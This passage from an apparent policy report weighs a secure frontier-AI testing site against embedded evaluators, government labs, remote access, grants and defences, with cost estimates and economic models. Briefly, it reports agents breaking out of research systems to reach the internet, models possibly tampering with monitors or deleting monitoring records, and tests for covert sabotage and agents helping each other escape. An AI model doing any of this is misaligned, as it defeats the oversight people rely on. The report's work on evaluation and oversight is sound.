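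But developers do sometimes act on test results. OpenAI slowed Astra's release after early results on its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first such decision by a leading developer. OpenAI also used tests to decide when to restart training after the September pause. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training.

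In both cases OpenAI ran the test, received the result and controlled what happened next. The second test had to take place on OpenAI's systems, because a model at a separate site can't find a badly configured service on the developer's systems. An outside facility would have to persuade the developer to act, or persuade a government that has the power to force it to. Persuasion may not be reliable, since Axios notes that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training.

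Before paying for a site, a funder could therefore ask developers to agree which results would delay a release and for how long. Suppose developers would otherwise act on half the alarms, and the agreement raised that to three-quarters. With the test that catches 70 per cent of dangerous models, this would add about $160 million per model to the value of testing. If developers still ignored half the alarms, improving the test to catch every dangerous model would add slightly less.

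## Testing without a dedicated site: developers' premises, existing government laboratories and remote access

Testers can get access to a frontier model without building their own site. They can work in the developer's offices, test the model in a government laboratory that already handles secrets, or send it questions while it stays on the developer's servers. By late 2026, developers and the US government had arrangements for all three.

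### Evaluators inside the developer

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer's premises and systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give such testers ongoing, "employee-like" access. The testers would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models, according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

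The weights stay with the developer, so embedding creates no second copy to steal. It also lets outsiders watch training, which a laboratory can't do if it receives only the finished model.

Evaluators soon published their own terms. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), developers should not own the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had.

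As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. The talks covered having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

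Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

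OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Depending on their task, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to judge whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

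These terms fall well short of employee-like access. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee not on an approved list, and it can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedding exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

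### What embedding costs and where it breaks

At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person per year, METR's six people at Anthropic cost $2.1 million a year, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI cost about $700,000. The developer supplies the desks and the chips. The $136 million a year that the CAISI+ site would cost could pay for about 65 teams of six.

Embedding loses the savings from sharing, because a team allowed to work at only one developer can't spread its cost over several. Four teams at each of five developers would cost $42 million a year, still less than a third of the price of the site. Finding 120 people who can do the work may be harder than paying for them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents,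 whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The usual criticism of outside evaluators is that they aren't independent enough. Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Evaluators can also have ties to one another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, so these two of OpenAI's four assessors may differ less than the list suggests.

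Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consultancy, is harder to defend because it appears to break the Forum's condition on other business. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025.

Redactions matter more for some subjects than for others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in the text. But Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's October study of the company's research speed. Competitors would learn a lot from such evidence, so developers will probably keep redacting it even if they act in good faith.

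Employees may also be reluctant to talk to evaluators. thezvi reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in outside safety work. All three criticised the November terms. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to say less.

### Executive Order 14409

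President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how well models can hack. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models reach that level.

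Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk apply to this access. Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

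Developers can also decline to give the government access to their models, since the order rules out any mandatory licence. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for letting companies refuse. The order provides no new money, so agencies have to pay for the tests from their existing budgets.

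A developer could satisfy the order with a secure connection to its own servers, since the order does not require the weights to move, and many developers would probably prefer this. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow tests in classified environments, and CAISI will study models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. By May it had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). Tests without safeguards show much of what a thief could do with stolen weights, though a thief could also retrain the model to give it new skills.

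Thirty days is less than Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI and about a quarter of Apollo's stay. It is probably long enough for a set of hacking tests, which computers can run and mark in days, but short for retraining, particularly if the weights have to move. If installing the model and adapting it to unfamiliar machines took, say, ten days, testers would lose a third of their time before they began.

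### Research centres and national laboratories

The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess models as well. These research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

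The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but thinks the cost is manageable. Time may be the bigger problem, since the assessor's work would have to fit into the same 30 days. The centres are also more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that depends on the department would be checking its own sponsor's work.

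The Energy Department's laboratories have large computers and staff who already work with nuclear secrets. Both the CAISI+ memo and the Senate's testbed bill propose using these laboratories. Testers would have to share the computers with scientists or buy their own chips. A set of 512 chips would cost $22 million a year, and 20 testers would cost $7 million. The total of $29 million would be about a fifth of the cost of the CAISI+ site, but it excludes any extra guards and building work.

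The cost of extra protection could cancel out much of that saving if, as IFP suspects, no existing facility meets SL-5. A room that is suitable for secret documents may not be suitable for a rack of AI chips. A developer that would refuse to send its weights to a new site because it was poorly protected would have the same reason to refuse a poorly protected existing site.

### Remote access

Remote testing is the cheapest option and the quickest to start. The developer keeps the weights and opens an account for the testers, and a full set of tests costs from a few dollars to several thousand. Developers can show testers much more than the public sees. For its pilot in early 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer.

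Remote testing usually reveals the questions to the developer, but secure computation can prevent this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind staff on another test, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for tests of hacking and tests by governments.

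A remote test can keep both the questions and the weights secret by using a chip with an area of memory that its owner can't read. The questions and the weights enter in encrypted form, and only the score comes out. However, chip makers' security promises generally don't cover physical attacks, and in a remote test the chip sits in the developer's building. This protection may be enough for a commercial benchmark, but a government would probably want more before sending questions about how to make a nerve agent.

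Remote testers still depend on the developer for any retraining, and they can't easily confirm that the model they are testing is the one the developer will release.

### How the options compare

The costs below use the estimates above, and the figure for the dedicated site includes CAISI+'s other work.

| | Embedded evaluators | Existing government laboratory | Remote access | Dedicated site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
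| Who holds the weights | Developer | Developer, or the laboratory for a time | Developer | The site, at least for a time |
| Independence | Weak, because the developer sets the terms | Strong towards developers, weaker towards government | Weak, because the developer chooses which model answers | Strong, if developers don't control its budget |
| Realism | Best for training and internal use | Good for hacking in isolation | Good for what a customer could do | Good for what a thief could do |
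| Secrecy of the questions | Poor | Good | Depends on the developer's chips | Good |
| Added theft risk | A few more insiders | High if the weights move | Very low | High |
| Time to start | One to two months in 2026 | Weeks, if rooms and chips are ready | Days | 18 months or more |
| Yearly cost | $2.1m per team of six | About $29m | Up to thousands of dollars per set of tests | About $136m |

Testing would be faster at a dedicated site once it was open, because the site could keep each developer's software installed and agreements in place. Embedded evaluators may have to negotiate again for each new assessment.

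None of the four fully solves the problem of realism, and better containment doesn't solve it either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the settings of the test.

### One more target

Moving weights to a shared site gives thieves another place to attack, and one break-in there could yield several companies' models.

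Suppose five developers each have a 4 per cent chance of having their best model stolen in a given year, and a shared site has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in (invented figures). The developers then lose an average of 0.2 models a year. If the site keeps copies of all five and a thief takes them all, the site adds an average of 0.05 a year. Losses rise by a quarter even though the site is much better protected than any developer. Keeping all five models in one place might also attract more effort from thieves, and if that raised the site's risk to 3 per cent, the site would add 0.15 a year.

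The site could delete each model after its tests. If each model stayed for 30 days a year, the site would add only about 0.004 stolen models a year, as long as the thief took what was there and left. But a spy who stayed hidden for a year could copy each model as it arrived, and the figure would return to 0.05. Deletion helps much less against such patient attackers, whom SL-5 is meant to stop. It also doesn't protect the test results, from which a thief could learn what each model can do and which safeguards fail.

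People who favour a shared site reply that some results from the developer's own machines can't be trusted. A developer could give testers a better-behaved version of the model, or train its next model on the testers' questions, taken from its logs. The model might also interfere without the developer's knowledge, through a flaw like the one METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitors. An embedded evaluator who relies on monitoring records would miss anything the model had removed from them, so some tests need a machine that the model has never been able to alter.

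Testers need their own machine, but it doesn't have to be at a shared site. They could put their computers in a locked room at the developer's offices, load the weights there and wipe them afterwards. Equipping the room with 128 chips would cost around $2 million a year at commercial rates. The weights would never leave the building, and the developer couldn't read the test questions as long as the testers controlled the room. For tests with classified data, though, the government would have to approve and guard a room at every developer.

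Testing at a shared site also can't prove that the developer has delivered the right model. Testers could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested with one from the released version, but they could do that at the developer's offices too.

### The Huawei laboratory in Banbury

Britain has already used a dedicated laboratory to test telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre looked for security weaknesses in products that British phone and internet companies used. It was in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belonged to an indirect subsidiary of Huawei, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). Huawei paid for it, and a government-led board oversaw it and reported every year to the National Security Adviser.

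The early reports were reassuring. For 2015–16, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* found that the centre had again done the required technical work, but offered "only limited assurance" about the risks.

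The HCSEC Oversight Board was equally guarded about the long term in its next report, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report*. Li and Soo reported that the board had found more significant problems in how Huawei engineered its products but had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause.

In 2020 the laboratory seemed to be working well, but its oversight board could still give only limited assurance. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* records that the laboratory's technical ability had improved in 2019, and that Ernst & Young auditors had no major concern about its ability to work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The board's report also described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest, and the board had seen nothing to make it confident that Huawei would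 complete its promised repairs.

Vendor ownership seems to have done the centre less harm than one might expect. It kept publishing unfavourable findings about its owner, probably because a government board oversaw it and auditors checked its independence. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such board, and adding one might do more for their independence than changing who pays them.

The centre could find faults, but it couldn't make Huawei write better software. The board also said it had "no direct locus" in Huawei's wider corporate strategy. A British site that tested American models would be in much the same position.

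The centre's favourable verdict for 2015–16 may partly reflect faults it hadn't yet found, although Huawei's products also changed. A new AI testing site could easily miss faults in its early years too, making its passes less reliable than they seem. Its job would also be harder, because an expert can read source code and point to the faulty line, but nobody can yet read model weights that way.

### Tests that have no substitute

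Many of the tests proposed for a dedicated site can be run elsewhere. Evaluators embedded at a developer are better placed to study training than those at a separate site, and an isolated hacking test can be run in a locked room at the developer's offices if an outsider checks that the network cable is unplugged.

Neither remote access nor embedding testers at the developer's premises works when a test requires retraining a model on classified data. A government might run such a test to learn how much a hostile state could improve a stolen model by training it on what that state already knows about chemical weapons. The weights and the classified data have to be in the same place, and the retrained weights may contain that data, so the developer can't have them back. An existing government laboratory could run the test, but only with enough modern chips, more than 30 days, and protection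 that the developer accepts.

Tests that put several companies' models on one isolated network also need a neutral site. Testers might want to know whether agents from different developers would help one another escape or hide each other's actions. Outside connections would break the isolation, so all the weights have to be on site, and developers are unlikely to send theirs to a rival's building.

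These tests might not fill a site. If ten models a year each needed three weeks of classified retraining, and testers also ran four two-week joint experiments, the work would occupy one cluster for 38 weeks of the year. These figures are also invented. That work could be done in a single well-protected room at an existing laboratory. A government would need a new site if developers refused to send their weights to any existing laboratory, or if there was more work than could be done in one room in a year.

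## What else the money could do: staff, research grants and defences

A government could run its most sensitive tests in one room at an existing laboratory for much less than a new site would cost. It could spend the difference on testers, research grants or defences against attack.

### Staff and the pay gap

The US government pays AI specialists far less than AI companies do. New PhD graduates at these companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Some specialists also own shares in private companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them.

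AISI has more freedom over pay. Its job advert *Research Scientist* offers £145,000 at the top level, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". With an employer's pension contribution of about 29 per cent of the base salary, a researcher at that level costs about £165,000 a year, excluding office space and equipment. AISI also got exceptions to the usual hiring rules. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) judges the experiment a success and reports that other public bodies now use the same approach.

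Higher pay can't remove the residence requirements for security clearance. AISI tells applicants that the ordinary level usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and that Developed Vetting, a stricter check, usually requires at least ten. A Canadian expert who moved to London in 2026 might have to wait until 2036 for Developed Vetting. A site that holds classified data therefore has to recruit from a much smaller pool than a team that tests models remotely.

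Raising pay to attract new staff can also cost more than their salaries alone. Suppose an institute employs 100 people at £150,000 and has to offer £200,000 to attract 20 more (invented figures). If it gives everyone the new rate, its pay bill rises by £9 million, or £450,000 for each extra person. An allowance like AISI's can lower that cost, because the employer can pay more for scarce skills without raising everyone's salary.

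### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory as a way to avoid federal pay rules. This would be another federally funded research and development centre, run by an outside organisation as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The Federation thinks some researchers would accept less than industry pay in return for freedom to publish, and notes that many top industry researchers have been looking for university jobs despite much lower salaries.

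A pilot with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full laboratory to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per person, just over half of IFP's figure of $350,000 for a federal tester. At IFP's figure, 700 people would cost $245 million a year, so the comparison probably understates the full laboratory's cost.

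The laboratory might not open sooner than a secure site. Recent centres of this type took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. The Commerce Department's existing centre, for cybersecurity, took 17 months from a notice of intent in April 2013 to a signed contract. A funder that wants more testers sooner should therefore give the money to a body that already exists.

Computing would cost the laboratory only millions of dollars a year, because its staff would mostly experiment on models that others had already trained. The Federation thinks the staff could do much of the security work without classified information, although some of them would need clearances.

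### Research grants

AISI's Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 reached the shortlist and 60 received grants. The average grant was £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to those 60, or less if AISI kept some for the second round. At £450,000 each, the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million.

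This gives a rough idea of how quickly the returns on grants fall. Another £18 million would go to proposals that reviewers took seriously, but £120 million would pay for about 267 projects. Unless many more good proposals arrived, AISI would have to fund a large number that it had rejected at the first stage. Some of those may have been good, since reviewers make mistakes, but a funder shouldn't assume that all 740 rejections were missed opportunities.

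AISI's other programmes are much smaller. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most, for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. A separate Challenge Fund has £5 million for grants with the same upper limit. Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* reports that the fund favours work that would not happen without the money. This is sensible, because a grant achieves nothing if the researcher would have done the work anyway.

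These announcements give the number of applications and awards but no measured results. The first alignment grants are less than a year old, so it's too early to expect many. A funder deciding between grants and a facility will eventually want to know how many developers adopted grant-funded methods, which is harder to count than published papers.

Private donors make much larger grants. Resolution, a new research organisation, has one worth up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, slightly more than the lowest estimate for setting up the CAISI+ site. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Coefficient Giving can therefore withhold about a third of the money if Resolution can't hire enough people, whereas it would be hard to withhold a third of the money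 for a building already under construction.

A funder also needs people who can tell good proposals from bad ones. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post advertising jobs at Coefficient Giving, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety within a few years, but that very few advisers can vet the opportunities. The post is meant to attract applicants, which is an obvious reason to stress the shortage. If the claim is right, extra money for grants will achieve less than the best unfunded proposals suggest, because nobody will have time to find them. Funding a facility commits a lot of money in one decision, but that decision needs more vetting than any single grant.

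### Defences that work whichever model causes harm

Testing helps only with models that someone brings to the testers. A hospital that has fixed the security flaws in its software is harder to attack with any model, including a stolen one or one that a foreign developer kept secret. It is also harder for human criminals to attack.

In October 2026 HM Treasury announced £130 million for cyber defences, with £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that will use AI agents to protect British computers and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £165 million is for biosecurity, with £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, but the credits can't be spent on salaries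 and probably cost the companies less than their face value.

Together these defences receive £295 million, about two and a half times AISI's increase. The announcement doesn't say what period these sums cover either. A funder could conclude that defences are the better investment, or that the next sum should go elsewhere because the most urgent defences now have money.

Defences and tests prevent some of the same harm, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to release a model, a dangerous model did $50 billion of harm and the best test was worth $0.64 billion per model. If defences halved the harm, the same test would be worth only $0.29 billion. The defences would be worth $0.5 billion without the test and $0.15 billion with it. Having both would be worth $0.79 billion, compared with the $1.14 billion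 obtained by adding their separate values.

The example leaves out models that no tester sees, where defences are the only protection. It also leaves out what people building defences can learn from tests. If testers find that models are much better at attacking hospital software than banking software, the government knows to look for weaknesses in hospital software first. But an ordinary hacking test can often show this without access to the model's weights or a secure site.

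Defences also take effect slowly, because thousands of organisations have to install them. A flaw stays dangerous on each computer until its owner repairs it. OpenAI's agents got out in July through a flaw that nobody knew about, so no owner could have repaired it.

### Whether people or buildings are the limit

Opponents of a new building argue that skilled people are scarcer than secure rooms. The pay gap, the clearance rules and METR's admission that it skips some models because of limited capacity support this argument. Supporters usually reply that even the best tester can't retrain a model on classified data without a secure place to do it.

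Both points can be correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team of testers costs 30 and produces 60 points of benefit on ordinary computers. A secure site costs 60 and produces no benefit without a team. Together they produce 100 points, because the team can also run the sensitive tests.

The team's manager could claim credit for all 100 points, since the site is useless without testers. The site's sponsor could claim 40, since that is how much the site adds to the team's work. Those claims come to 140 points for a plan that yields 100, so the funder can't value the team and the site separately and add the results. It has to compare complete plans that it could carry out with the same budget of 90:

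| Plan | Money spent | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One team and the site | 90 | 100 |
| Three teams, no site | 90 | 104 |
| Two teams, because nobody can recruit a third | 60 | 85 |

The table assumes that benefit rises with the square root of the number of teams. If the funder can hire three teams, they provide slightly more benefit than the site. If it can hire only two, the site is the better choice unless the remaining 30 would yield more than 15 points elsewhere. A shortage of people can therefore favour the site, as long as the site makes the available people more productive.

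The argument fails if the site takes too much of the team's time. If approvals and security rules reduce the team's output by a sixth, the site and the team together yield only 83 points, less than two ordinary teams would. This could easily happen under the draft SL-5 rules, which don't let testers write and run code interactively next to the weights.

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to budget more for computing and for salaries, and it seems to see staff and computing as complementary. A government that is unsure about a site should probably hire testers first and start vetting them early, because testing can't start at a new site without cleared testers, and they can work at an existing laboratory until the site opens.

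### How large the total should be

Economists have tried to estimate how much a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US yearly output per person (about $85,000). For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

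In his model, people give up some consumption every year until the danger arrives. The chance of extinction that remains can be written as:

remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(s × T)]

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. Society spends a share s of GDP each year for T years. Jones's main case sets δ at 1 per cent, φ and ξ at one half, and T at ten years, and gives no weight to future generations.

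The best choice of s is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Over ten years, this adds up to 1.58 times annual GDP, which eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67 per cent chance of extinction.

| Change from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
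| A year of GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year of GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend is lower when spending works very well, because society needs less of it, and when it works badly, because it achieves less. It falls to zero if spending works badly enough. Jones's approximate rule is to spend nothing if ξ × T × W is below 1, where W is the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of income. In the main case W is 0.6 and ξ × T × W is 3. By that rule, society should spend nothing if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about a sixth of the removable risk. If it would eliminate a fifth, however, the best amount is 7.2 per cent of GDP.

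Nobody has measured ξ. Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, and the optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. The zero results depend partly on the shape of his formula, which ties the effect of the first dollar to the effect of a whole year of GDP. In reality, the first few billion dollars might achieve a lot even if the next trillion achieved almost nothing.

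Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, even at the low end of experts' estimates of the risk. But that is what society should pay to make a good outcome certain, which no real programme can do. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to guard against catastrophes, without appeal to the distant future.

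Governments don't behave as if they agreed. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States paid at most $3 billion for asteroid deflection, another defence against something that could kill everyone, and that this lowered the ten-year risk to Americans by 12 in a million. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones. With a value that low and everything else unchanged, Jones's rule would recommend spending nothing on AI risk. Chevalier accepts that Jones's figures may still be right about what society ought to spend, since the public may misjudge small risks and countries may leave the cost to others.

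How soon the money takes effect also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computers among stronger models, safety research and customers. In one scenario, AI has a 75 per cent chance of escaping human control. Moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51 per cent and reduces the services customers receive during the dangerous period by 11.5 per cent. These percentages come from assumptions and are not forecasts. Early research helps most because it reduces all the danger that comes later. The dangerous period in this scenario lasts 18 months, which is also the minimum construction time for the CAISI+ site. A site started at the beginning of the period would open at the end of it at the earliest, while a research group that already had staff and computers could use extra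 money straight away.

Even if Jones is right about the total, his result does not show that a testing facility is the best use of additional money. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, over 2,000 times the yearly cost of the CAISI+ site. His model uses a single figure for how well all spending works, so the same argument would support salaries, grants, defences or a badly designed facility equally well. Making the case for a testing facility requires a separate estimate of how well it would work.

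### Why large projects depend on one another

Society also faces possible catastrophes other than AI. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several should not necessarily prevent them all, even if each would be worth preventing on its own.

In their simplest example, a society consumes 1 unit now and would consume 1 unit later, but two catastrophes will each halve its later consumption. It can prevent either one by giving up 35 per cent of its consumption both now and later. It would be willing to give up as much as 40 per cent to prevent one, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, the totals are:

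| Catastrophes prevented | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Neither | −5.00 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

The society should prevent exactly one of the two catastrophes. Paying for the first project leaves it poorer, so the second sacrifice hurts more. It would give up 40 per cent of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe alone, but only 60 per cent to prevent both.

Ranking catastrophes by the benefit of preventing them relative to the cost can also fail. In another example with three catastrophes, preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. A society that could prevent only one should choose the first, but if it can prevent more than one, the best plan is to prevent the other two and accept the first.

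These results apply to spending on the scale of Jones's model. A country that spent 16 per cent of its GDP on AI risk would have to reconsider how much it could afford to spend on the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. A site that costs $136 million a year is far too small to change how much Americans value another dollar, and Martin and Pindyck accept that the ordinary test works for a few small projects. Whether the site is worth funding still depends on other projects if they share a fixed budget with it or reduce the same harm, as tests and defences do.

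### The case for schools, health or tax cuts

A minister could accept that AI is dangerous and still prefer to spend the money on a hospital. A news item published alongside Eastern Eye's *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK-led effort to improve AI safety* reports shortages of scanners and beds. It also cites the Institute for Public Policy Research's finding that Britain was second worst among 22 countries for deaths that treatment could have prevented. Health spending has reached £242 billion. If that is a yearly figure, AISI's extra £120 million would cover only about four hours of it. But the money could buy a lot of scanners, and doctors could count the patients they treated. Schools can also measure some of their results.

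If saving a life is valued at $10 million, the CAISI+ site is worth its yearly cost of $136 million if it saves an average of about 14 American lives a year. It could do this by lowering the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country by 1 in 25 million. It would have to achieve much more to match spending the money on cheap health care in poor countries. If such a programme saves a life for every $5,000 (an assumed figure), $136 million would save about 27,000 people. To save as many on average, the site would have to lower the yearly chance of human extinction by about 1 in 300,000.

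Someone who takes extinction seriously may find even that easy to believe. A sceptic can fairly answer that nobody could detect a change of that size, and that a funder who accepts such arguments could justify almost any project. The sceptic has the stronger case on evidence, since health programmes can count deaths and no testing site has shown that it prevented any. But most measures against rare disasters also lack such evidence, so a funder who insisted on it would not pay for them until after a disaster.

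Donors who can choose freely have paid for both. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, according to the post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. That is more than six times Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

A tax cut of £120 million would give each British resident less than £2, but the money would certainly reach them, and they could spend it as they liked. Taxes also discourage some work and investment, so raising a pound costs the economy more than a pound. If that extra cost were 20 pence (again an assumption), any public project would need to yield at least £1.20 of benefit for each pound spent, and a secure site would have to do so every year it stayed open.

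Some rival uses of the money would help people even if AI turns out less dangerous than many experts fear. Disease surveillance is useful against ordinary flu, and fixing flaws in software helps keep out ordinary criminals. Fist and colleagues include such measures, which help society withstand disruption, among their low-regret policies. A secure testing site has fewer everyday uses, so the case for it depends more on how dangerous frontier models are.

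## Who should pay and what users should be charged

A secure testing site would cost about $136 million a year. Taxpayers, developers, donors and foreign governments could all contribute. The choice of funder matters because people who pay for tests may try to influence the results. User fees matter too, because a badly set fee can leave a useful site empty.

### Who benefits and who creates the risk

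One principle is that whoever benefits from the tests should pay for them. Developers benefit because a test can save them from an expensive accident, but most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. In the earlier example, a dangerous model did $50 billion of harm, and the best test was worth about $640 million per model to society. Suppose the developer would bear a tenth of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers (an invented share). The value of the test to the developer, in billions, is then:

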